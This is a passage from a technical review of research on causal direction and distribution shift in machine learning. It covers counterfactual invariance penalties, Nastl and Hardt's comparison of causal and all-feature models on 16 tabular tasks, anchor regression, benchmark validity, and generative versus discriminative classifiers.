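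The theory doesn't clearly predict a larger gain in the causal direction either. If P(Y | X) stays the same, the old data remain useful, which is why Jin and colleagues expected adaptation to work well. But the unadapted model should then already do well, leaving less to gain, unless the new inputs lie where it had little training data. An average gain of 5.18 points could come from cause-to-effect models that were robust or from ones that failed badly and were easy to repair. Distinguishing these cases would require the models' scores on the original text, which the averages leave out.

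Jin and colleagues also excluded translation studies on unfamiliar words, because the mechanism might have changed. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of what happens when mechanisms stay the same, but it removes some of the shifts that engineers most need to worry about.

### Do translations have a shorter description in the causal direction?

Independence of mechanisms may hold for gene splicing but fail for language. To check, Jin and colleagues used the idea that if a cause and its mechanism carry no information about each other, describing them separately takes no extra space. Describing the effect first, and then the cause given the effect, may take more space because it can repeat information.

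The shortest possible description of a dataset is impossible to compute, so they used neural networks to approximate it. They trained a model on the first part of a dataset, measured how many bits it needed to encode the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated. Text that the model predicts well needs fewer bits. They did this for six sets of translations whose original language they knew:

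| Original and translation | Original first (kilobits) | Translation first (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish to English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English to French | 524 | 590 |
| French to English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish to French | 759 | 811 |
| French to Spanish | 721 | 761 |

Starting with the original gives the shorter description in five of the six sets. Six coin tosses would produce at least five heads about 11% of the time. Jin and colleagues say they know of no good way to test whether the difference in any one set is significant.

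The exception is the English–French pair, where the description is shorter in both datasets if it starts with English, whichever language was the original. For this pair, the choice of languages or models therefore seems to matter more than causal direction. Jin and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small size, or grammar and meaning shared between the languages, could explain the exception. The other two pairs are better evidence for the theory, because in each the shorter order reverses when the original language does.

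### Changes that shouldn't affect a prediction

Causal direction also affects how an engineer should try to make a text classifier robust. A common test is to change something irrelevant in the text and see whether the prediction changes. If replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" makes the classifier rate a review as less positive, it is responding to a detail it should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formally defined this kind of test in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

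Let Z be the property that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A review is written only once, so nobody can observe both versions of it. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which properties a counterfactually invariant predictor must have in ordinary data. Such a predictor can use only W, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. How W relates to Z in the data depends on the causal direction.

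If Y causes the text, as when a film's star rating shapes its review, then Y affects W. Suppose Z is the film's genre, and comedies get better ratings in this dataset. Knowing the genre then tells you something about the rating, and so about W. Once you know the rating, the genre tells you nothing more about W. A counterfactually invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

f(X) is independent of Z given Y

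If the text causes Y, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the result changes. Let Z be the review's tone, and suppose that a hidden common cause, the type of product, affects both the tone and the votes. W and the product type both influence the votes, but they don't influence each other. W therefore carries no information about tone, and the predictor must satisfy

f(X) is independent of Z

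Holding Y fixed would be a mistake here because W and Z are associated among reviews with the same label. For example, a vague review that got many helpful votes was probably for a product whose buyers vote generously, which is a clue to the review's tone.

Selection changes the condition again. Suppose there is no hidden common cause, but the people who compiled the data were more likely to keep some combinations of tone and helpfulness than others. Tone is then associated with helpfulness in the dataset, and so with W. If the association is *purely spurious*, meaning that the rest of the text doesn't help predict Y once W and Z are known, then W and Z are independent among reviews with the same label. The predictor must therefore be independent of Z given Y, even though the text causes Y.

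These numbers illustrate all three cases:

- **Star ratings.** A predictor calls a film review positive if it contains "wonderful", which appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones in every genre. In this dataset, 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of romance reviews are positive.
- **Helpfulness with a common cause.** A predictor calls a review helpful if it is detailed, as half of all reviews are. Book reviews are upbeat, and readers find 90% of the detailed ones and 50% of the vague ones helpful. Electronics reviews are critical, and the figures are 60% and 20%.
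- **Helpfulness with selection.** Readers find 80% of detailed reviews and 20% of vague ones helpful, whatever the tone. The compilers then discard three quarters of the upbeat reviews that readers found unhelpful.

| Case | Share of all reviews that the predictor accepts | Share among truly positive or helpful reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | Comedy 74%, romance 42% | Comedy 90%, romance 90% |
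| Helpfulness with a common cause | Upbeat 50%, critical 50% | Upbeat 64%, critical 75% |
| Helpfulness with selection | Upbeat 68%, critical 50% | Upbeat 80%, critical 80% |

None of these predictors uses genre or tone. Requiring equal shares overall would wrongly rule out the predictor for star ratings, and requiring equal shares for each label would wrongly rule out the first helpfulness predictor.

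A predictor can pass the right check without being counterfactually invariant. The check tests whole distributions, so the predictor's answers for individual reviews could still change in ways that cancel out.

### Experiments on product reviews

To enforce these conditions, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with an added penalty. A *marginal penalty* grows with the difference between the distributions of predictions at different values of Z. A *conditional penalty* grows with the same difference, computed separately for each label.

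They first built an artificial version of the problem from Amazon clothing reviews. They attached one meaningless suffix to "the" and "and" when Z was 1 and another when Z was 0, and made Z associated with the star rating. They treated predicting the rating as an effect-to-cause task, because reviewers write to explain a score. After training with the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to make the predicted probabilities stable made the model very inaccurate.

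They then used the same kind of reviews for two more natural tasks, with sentiment as the property that shouldn't affect the prediction. In the cause-to-effect task, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful. In the effect-to-cause task, it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the task's causal direction made the predictions more stable. In the effect-to-cause task, the marginal penalty made them less stable than using no penalty.

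The matching penalty also gave the best results under distribution shift. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label "helpful", and the test sets gradually reversed this association. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply in both tasks. The matching penalty made accuracy somewhat lower on data like the training data but higher after the shift.

In the cause-to-effect task, the model without a penalty did worse than chance once 80% of positive reviews counted as helpful. Predicting in the causal direction didn't prevent this, because the shift changed P(Y | X). Veitch and colleagues created the association by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so the same review with the same votes could count as helpful in one test and unhelpful in another. Because they chose the strength of each association, the experiment is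 much better evidence about penalties than about which direction is more fragile in practice.

Another test used MultiNLI, a dataset where the association arose naturally. Annotators received a sentence and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a second sentence to fit, so the label caused the text. They often used words like "not" when writing contradictions, and models learn to rely on this. The conditional penalty greatly improved *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handles worst, with little loss in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

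### What the theory guarantees in each direction

Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best such predictor in a new environment, provided that only the spurious association between Y and Z changes and the overall frequency of each label stays the same. For effect-to-cause tasks, they need no further assumptions about how the association arose. For cause-to-effect tasks, the association must be purely spurious. If it comes from a hidden common cause, the effects of that cause and of the text on Y must also be additive.

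For this kind of shift, the guarantee is therefore easier to obtain when predicting causes from effects, the opposite of what one might expect from the task claim. But holding the label frequencies fixed excludes label shift, which is what makes predicting causes from effects fragile in the original argument.

The best counterfactually invariant predictor also isn't always the best predictor. Suppose "unfunny" appears only in negative reviews of comedies. The word depends on genre, so a counterfactually invariant predictor can't use it, even though it is a reliable sign of a negative review in every environment.

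Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extended the analysis to cases where nobody has recorded Z and the engineer knows only which environment each example came from. They found that removing the influence of Z has different consequences for robustness in different causal structures:

- **The label causes the inputs.** The predictor's error can change only because the label frequencies change. If positive reviews go from 50% to 80% of the total, each contributes 1.6 times as much to the average error as before and each negative review 0.4 times as much, so the error can't rise by more than 60%.
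- **The inputs cause the label, and a hidden common cause affects the label and Z.** There is no guarantee without further assumptions. Book buyers might value long reviews while electronics buyers prefer short ones, in which case no single rule is right for both.
- **The inputs include both causes and effects of the label.** The invariant predictor uses only the direct causes, as the feature claim recommends, and is the best predictor from those inputs in every environment.

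Wang and Veitch think that label frequencies often change little in practice, so an invariant predictor will often be robust in effect-to-cause tasks. Invariant risk minimization fails when those frequencies differ between environments, so they propose reweighting the examples to give every environment the same label frequencies, which restores the method's justification in effect-to-cause tasks. Many engineers already do this, often without documenting it, and Wang and Veitch argue that it amounts to assuming a different causal structure.

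### When the right condition is hard to enforce

In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) tested the two conditions on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as Z. Fairness researchers call the conditions *separation* (predictions are independent of sex given the diagnosis) and *independence* (predictions are independent of sex overall).

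Separation makes a model's error stable in this setting. The total error is a weighted average of the errors for women and men with pneumonia and for healthy women and men. If a model satisfies separation, its average error is the same for women and men with the same diagnosis, so changing the share of women among the pneumonia patients changes the weights but not the total.

In the training data, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network did best on similar data, but its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened and reversed. Penalizing the overall difference between predictions for women and men led the network to rely on sex in the opposite direction, because it could predict pneumonia equally often for both only by offsetting the real difference in how common it was.

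The network still relied on sex to some extent with the conditional penalty, which should have prevented this. Makar and D'Amour trained it on 64 images at a time, of which about 19 would show pneumonia and only about two of those would come from men, too few for a reliable comparison. Another penalty worked better. It gives more weight to rare combinations of sex and pneumonia, so that the two become unrelated in the weighted data, and then compares women and men overall. With these proportions, an image of a man with pneumonia would have a weight of 6.6 and an image of a woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. Such large weights can also make training unstable, so Makar and D'Amour recommend checking which penalty carries over better from training data to validation data.

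The paper's results depend on the signs of disease looking much the same in both groups. The paper gives electrocardiograms as a counterexample, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults. A model that ignored age would lose information it needs.

### When the source of a text predicts its label

Engineers often combine text from several sources, which can accidentally create associations like these. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) examines clinical notes about drug abuse from two sources that differ in their language and in how often they mention it. A model can learn to recognize the source from its style and use the source to guess the label.

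In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call a change in the relationship between source and label *provenance shift*. In their example, one hospital contributes notes that staff picked because they were likely to mention substance abuse. When the hospital later submits its ordinary notes, the model overestimates how many mention substance abuse.

Tan and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor is robust to this shift in both causal directions if the overall label frequencies stay the same. In the cause-to-effect case, they also assume that a note would have the same label whichever source it came from. This assumption suits their example, where the hospital's choice of notes created the association. With it, the same condition, independence of source given the label, applies in both directions, as in the selection case of Veitch and colleagues. Tan and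 colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause of source and label would require a different condition when the text causes the label.

They compared ordinary training with 17 other methods on three datasets. In training, 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and the test reversed these figures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in the test for some of the methods:

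| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Hiding the source overall | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Hiding the source within each label | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Repeating rare examples | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding common examples | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

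The methods in the second and third rows train a second network to guess the source from the main network's representation, and train the main network to make this difficult. Hiding the source within each label is meant to enforce the condition that the theory recommends, but it did no better on average than hiding the source overall or than ordinary training. This result is less encouraging than Veitch and colleagues' result on product reviews, perhaps because the condition is hard to enforce, as it was with the X-rays, or because style and content are too entangled to separate, a possibility Tan and colleagues mention.

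The two simplest methods did best. Both balance the training data so that each source has the same share of positive examples and knowing the source no longer helps predict the label. An engineer can do this without knowing whether the text or the label came first.

Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on data like the training data poorly predicted worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift predicted it much better, accounting for 86% to 97% of the variation in each dataset. They therefore recommend testing a model on artificially shifted data before using it, to see how quickly its performance declines.

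Balancing requires a record of where each text came from and enough examples of every combination of source and label. Tan and colleagues considered only two sources and two labels at a time. With hundreds of sources, many of them rare, discarding examples until every source had the same share of positives could leave very little to train on.

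## Sixteen tabular prediction tasks: causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested the feature claim on 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, social benefits and politics. They trained some models on causes of the target and others on every available feature, then compared them in a new domain. Nobody had added a misleading input to the data, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST so that an effect of the label would mislead the model, and researchers designed many of the shifts in the text experiments. Some of the 16 tasks mix causes and effects of the target, so the results are evidence about the feature claim but not the task claim.

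### Sorting the features

The data are tables in which a row usually describes one person and each column records something about them, such as age or occupation. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using medical and social research, advice from government institutions and the help of a medical practitioner:

- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
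- **Arguably causal features** include all the causal features. They also include features that may both affect the target and be affected by it, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect it.
- **Anticausal features** are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

One task is to predict whether someone has diabetes, and its domains are racial groups. Of its 25 features, Nastl and Hardt counted four as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status (because marital stress raises the risk). They counted obesity as only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They put diet, exercise and current smoking in the same group, because people often change these habits after a diagnosis. The six anticausal features include high blood pressure, heart disease, stroke and health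 insurance (the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured).

The number of features in each group varies widely between tasks:

| Task | Causal | Arguably causal | All | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 15 | 23 | New England |
| Unemployment | 11 | 21 | 26 | People without a high school diploma |
| Voting | 8 | 36 | 54 | The US South |
| High blood pressure | 5 | 14 | 18 | Overweight and obese people |
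| Death in hospital | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 | Patients insured by Medicare |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had enough data from at least two training domains. They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the old domain. They then discarded a model if another with the same features beat it in both domains. This step uses results from the new domain, but it treats every set of features alike. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and about 460,000 more for further comparisons and robustness checks.

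### Results

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did better than causal ones in both domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features often did little more than predict the majority label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
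| Anticausal features alone did extremely badly in the new domain | 2 of 5 |
| Adding anticausal features to causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) or a similar method beat ordinary models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Unsurprisingly, models using all features did best in the old domain, since a model can learn to ignore a useless input. The feature claim implies that the extra features should hurt accuracy in a new domain, but they didn't. Models using only causal features had a smaller drop in accuracy in just one task, predicting death in hospital, and only because they predicted the majority label.

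The advantage was much larger in the income task than in the diabetes task, where the models differed by only about a point because always answering "no" is right nearly nine times in ten.

Models trained on all features and models trained on only the arguably causal ones had indistinguishable drops in accuracy in 15 of the 16 tasks. This result is less informative than it looks, because in seven tasks more than 80% of the features were arguably causal. In the sepsis task, the two sets differed by a single feature, the hospital.

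The results for anticausal features are the most direct evidence against the feature claim. Models using only these features did no better in the old domain than always predicting the majority label, yet adding the features improved models that already had the causes. This may be because a feature improves accuracy only when it changes which answer is more likely. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds. High blood pressure then raises the chance from 10% to 25%, so the best answer is still "no". But if someone's age and weight already put the chance at 30%, high blood pressure raises it to 56%, and the best answer becomes "yes".

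Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. The results usually fell between those of ordinary models using causal features and those of ordinary models using arguably causal features. Theoretical work by Ahuja and colleagues had suggested that IRM should be more useful when some inputs are effects of the target. These experiments were a weak test of that idea, because Nastl and Hardt considered features anticausal in only two of the eight tasks, income and unemployment. They also chose settings by accuracy in the old domain, which, as in DomainBed, disadvantages methods that give up some of that accuracy for stability.

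Algorithms that search for causes in the data were no more helpful. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use it. Another algorithm identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes and working few weeks in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the causation probably runs the other way in both cases. In a preliminary test, a third algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

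### Which extra features helped

Nastl and Hardt removed anticausal and non-causal features one at a time to see why they were useful. Marital status helped to predict income, and opinions on abortion and gun control helped to predict voting. Nastl and Hardt found no clear evidence that these features cause the outcomes, but suggest that the features carry stable information about a person's economic position or social group. Such features can serve as proxies for unrecorded causes.

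They also tested 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. No set did significantly better than the full set, except in the task of predicting whether a student using an online learning tool will answer a question correctly at the first attempt. In that task, models did better in new schools without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, because some skills are harder than others.

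Nastl and Hardt note that the mix of skills differs considerably between schools, but they don't explain the result. Schools may teach the skills at different times, so rounding could be hard for students in one school and easy for those in another. In that case, the mechanism would differ between schools, and a causal feature would be unstable.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

These results don't contradict the theorem behind the feature claim, which concerns the worst case:

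R_new(causal predictor) ≤ min over f of max over Q of R_Q(f)

Here R is the expected error, and Q ranges over every environment that interventions on the inputs could create. The causal predictor's error in the new environment is therefore no larger than the lowest worst-case error any predictor can achieve.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the target has one cause and one effect. The causal rule was much less accurate in training, but it was the only rule whose error stayed bounded when someone could set the effect to any value.

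The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs lack a direct cause of Y or if the mechanism producing Y changes. It also covers arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, which is why it leads to such a cautious predictor. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that tabular data usually meet its conditions.

They note that social scientists don't expect causal relationships to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A predictor that relied on class size would use a real cause but could still fail in a new state.

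### Mild and strong shifts

An example shows how the size and type of a shift determine which features are better. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a risk factor for a disease. The disease affects 70% of the patients with the risk factor and 30% of the others, so predicting from the risk factor is right 70% of the time. A symptom matches the disease 90% of the time, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the risk factor. A model with both inputs will always predict disease when the symptom is present and no disease when it is absent, because the symptom is much stronger evidence than the risk factor.

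| Change in the new clinic | Risk factor only | Risk factor and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| The symptom matches the disease 80% of the time | 70% | 80% |
| The symptom matches the disease 60% of the time | 70% | 60% |
| The risk factor matches the disease 60% of the time | 60% | 90% |

In the second row, the model with both inputs is still more accurate than the causal model, even though it loses ten points and the causal model loses none. The causal model is better only when the symptom becomes less reliable than the risk factor. In the last row, the mechanism that produces the disease has changed, and including the symptom makes the model more robust to that change.

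In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did best only when a strong shift affected the anticausal features alone. When the shift affected the target, the causes or hidden common causes, using all features was best.

An engineer doesn't have to choose between these extremes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. It uses a variable A, called an anchor, that records where each example came from, and it minimizes

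E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ E[(E[r | A])²]

where r is the prediction error. The first term measures how much the errors vary within each environment, and the second measures how far the average error in each environment is from zero. The constant γ sets the weight of the second term, and γ = 1 gives ordinary regression.

Their example has a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise

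Y = X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression gives X a coefficient of 1.67 because a high X is also a sign of a high H. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives it a coefficient of 1.29. If an intervention replaces A with a fixed shift in X, the equations give these mean squared errors:

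| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient gives the same error for every shift, but it is best only for shifts above about 3.5. Ordinary regression has a lower error for shifts below 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times as large. In this example, γ = 5 covers shifts of up to about 2.2.

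The causal coefficient also doesn't protect against changes in H. If H rises by 2 and nothing else shifts, the causal rule's error rises to 21, while ordinary regression's rises to only 10.3. In a similar model, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that ordinary regression did better than the causal coefficient for every shift in H they tried. This weakness could be important because real datasets often lack some causes.

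Anchor regression still requires the user to choose γ, which means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies anchor regression to intensive-care records, where the direction and size of past differences between data sources determine which shifts the method protects against.

### When one rule is best in every domain

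Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all features might work so well. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, meaning that it contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, then the most accurate classifier in one domain is also the most accurate in all of them. Ordinary models often come close to that classifier on tabular data with few features, so an engineer should fit the best possible model to all available features.

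This argument is correct under covariate shift. If New England has more lawyers than other regions, but lawyers with the same recorded features are equally likely to have a high income everywhere, the best classifier is the same everywhere. But it can fail under label shift. In the earlier medical example, lowering the disease rate to 5% changed the best rule from following the test to predicting that everyone is healthy.

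Removing features can also make a model less robust, as Blaas and colleagues showed for diagnostic models that ignore a patient's age. Some of the features that Nastl and Hardt left out of their causal models might similarly have made those models more robust.

### Missing causes and uncertain sorting

A defender of the feature claim could object that the comparison was unfair because the causal models lacked important causes. In the income task, the four causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth. The causal models left out education and occupation, which most economists would use to predict income. These were classed as only arguably causal, because people with more money can afford more education and can be choosier about jobs.

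This objection is a good defence of the theorem, but it does little to support the feature claim as practical advice, because engineers rarely know or record every cause of something like income. If causal features are useful only when the list of causes is complete, removing the other features is risky when some causes are missing. The arguably causal sets were less strict and performed closer to the full feature sets, but they may contain some effects of the target.

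The sorting of features is uncertain, and Nastl and Hardt advise caution about using their lists in later research. Moving a single feature didn't change their conclusions, apart from the unusual result in the learning tool. Several misplaced features together still might, although the random sets of features are some reassurance.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses the lists to test whether an algorithm that looks for stable rules can find causes. On four of six datasets, the algorithm identified more of the listed causes than a version that doesn't look for stability. This result is better than those of the causal search algorithms, but finding more causes doesn't show that a model will be more accurate in a new domain.

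### Can standard benchmarks reveal the problem?

Another objection is that the shifts in these datasets may be too mild. In the clinic example, if the symptom's reliability fell only to 80% in a benchmark, the model that relied on it would always score higher. Among models that relied on the symptom to different degrees, the most accurate in the old clinic would also be the most accurate in the new one. This pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, is common in published benchmarks, and some researchers have taken it as evidence that spurious features rarely do much harm.

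Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a shift really tests reliance on spurious features, accuracy in the old domain should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy in the new one. An earlier version of the work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the non-causal associations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. Most of the widely used benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined showed the strong positive correlation, which is known as accuracy on the line.

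Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly by looking for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Testing the model at a new hospital where treated patients also have tubes wouldn't reveal the problem, but the model could miss patients who have not yet had treatment.

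The audit covered image and text datasets, so it doesn't establish that Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks are unsuitable. Accepting only benchmarks where relying on spurious features does harm also risks circularity, because those benchmarks can show which methods prevent the harm but not how often it happens. Nastl and Hardt's results are still evidence that such harm is uncommon when the shift is between US regions, insurance types or schools, at least in terms of average accuracy.

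But averages can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of examples within standard test sets on which models that were more accurate in the old domain were less accurate in the new one. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, and the correlation between accuracy in the two domains was as low as −0.9. On chest X-rays, for example, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

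A search for failures can find some by chance, but a medically recognizable group like this one is harder to dismiss as chance. In tabular data, using all features could also improve average accuracy while harming a minority, and the average wouldn't reveal the harm.

Other comparisons also suggest that the strength of the shift is crucial. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that methods designed to generalize to new domains did significantly better than ordinary training only when the spurious association was extreme. In those cases, ordinary models did worse than chance once the association reversed, and the specialized methods, though better, were still far less accurate than a model trained without the spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) distinguishes datasets such as Coloured MNIST, where a simple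 misleading signal changes a lot, from those in DomainBed, where the changes are complex and subtle. It argues that methods like IRM are better suited to the first kind.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares worst-group accuracy on several image datasets built to measure spurious features. It finds that methods that do well on Waterbirds, which tests whether a model relies on the background to identify birds, tend to do badly on NICO++. A method's success on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it will work on an unfamiliar shift.

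### Clinical tasks where causal models may help

Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases where causal reasoning might be more useful. In one, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their chance of dying. Sending them home because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that made it accurate.

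This strongly supports causal models, but not the feature claim. Asthma isn't an effect of dying from pneumonia, so removing anticausal features would have left it in the model. The researchers needed to model how asthma affected treatment and how treatment affected survival, because the proposed policy would change the treatment.

In the other case, researchers trained models on 2001 and 2002 data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and tested them on later years. Performance fell sharply when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, because the new system recorded measurements differently. Models did much better when experts first grouped different recordings of the same quantity, such as several ways of entering blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this result could support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But the grouping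 might also help because it gives the same measurement the same name in both systems, whether that measurement is a cause or an effect of the outcome.

Nastl and Hardt's task of predicting death in hospital uses the same database, but the new domain consists of patients insured by Medicare. Testing on the years after 2008 instead would have exposed their models to a change that had already made other models trained on these records fail.

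## Image and text benchmarks: generative against discriminative classifiers

The tabular comparisons varied the inputs a model could use. To test the model claim, researchers instead compare two classifiers on the same task and inputs: a discriminative one, which learns P(Y | X), and a generative one, which learns P(X | Y).

### Why model the effect given the cause?

Schölkopf and colleagues recommended the generative approach when Y causes X, because an engineer can then learn P(X | Y) once and combine it with the P(Y) of each new environment. P(X | Y) may also be simpler to learn, as it was in their example with uniform noise.

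Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised the opposite, solving the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first. For example, a classifier can distinguish cows from camels without being able to generate images of either.

A discriminative classifier can also adapt to a new P(Y) if its probabilities are accurate. The engineer multiplies each label's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales them to add up to 1. In the medical example, this gives the right probability of illness after the disease becomes rarer. The generative classifier therefore has an advantage only if it learns a better approximation from limited data.

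### Fewer examples but a higher final error

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied when this happens. They compared naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent given the label, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. Used as spam filters, both add up a score for each word and differ only in how they choose the scores. Naive Bayes sets them by counting how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, while logistic regression chooses them directly to predict the label.

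With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear rule. Naive Bayes may learn a worse one, for instance by counting "free" and "prize" as two separate pieces of evidence even if they always appear together.

But naive Bayes can approach its final error with far less data. With n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n in the worst case. Naive Bayes may need a number proportional only to log n, provided enough features carry information about the label. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies n by 100 but only doubles log n. Naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately, and the chance that an estimate is far off falls exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough to make many more estimates reliable.

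Ng and Jordan therefore expected naive Bayes to do better with little data and logistic regression to catch up as the training set grew. Their experiments on 15 datasets supported this, although later researchers have questioned how reliable the pattern is. Ng and Jordan split each dataset at random into training and test data, so their experiments didn't involve distribution shift.

Blöbaum, Shimizu and Washio (2015), in *Discriminative and Generative Models in Causal and Anticausal Settings*, applied discriminative and generative models to datasets from the 2012 paper on causal direction. Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors* that the generative models did better in effect-to-cause tasks than in cause-to-effect ones. This fits the 2012 recommendation. However, some datasets may be easier than others, and doing well on a dataset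 doesn't show that a model will stay accurate when the environment changes.

Garrido Mejia and colleagues also found a theoretical link between causal direction and the two kinds of model. They imagine a researcher who knows only the averages, variances and covariances of two inputs and a yes-or-no target, and who chooses the most random distribution that fits these facts, first for the causes and then for the effects. The result is logistic regression if the inputs cause the target, and *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) if the target causes the inputs. LDA is a generative classifier that describes the inputs for each label with a bell curve, using the same spread for every label. The two methods draw parallel boundaries between the labels, so choosing between them makes little difference when the researcher has all these facts.

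Causal direction matters more when data linking one of the inputs to the label is missing. Suppose a doctor knows how coughing relates to a disease and how coughing relates to tiredness, but has no data on tiredness and the disease together. If the disease causes both symptoms, the correlation between them suggests that tiredness is also a sign of the disease. If the inputs were instead two risk factors, a correlation between them would not show whether the second affects the disease.

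### How to classify with an image generator or a language model

Naive Bayes describes photographs poorly because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) instead builds classifiers from modern image and text generators.

For images they used *diffusion models*, which generate pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the correct label. To classify a new image, the program adds noise ε to it and measures how well the network can predict that noise when given each possible label y:

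average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε‖² over many samples of noise

Here xₜ is the noisy image and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The program chooses the label with the lowest average error. If the picture shows a duck, the network should predict the noise better when given the label "waterbird" than when given "landbird".

Classifying with a diffusion model resembles the search that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, since it tries every label and checks how well each one explains the image. But their guarantee requires the true causal model. The diffusion model learns from examples which image features tend to accompany each label, and these may include the background, such as the water behind a duck.

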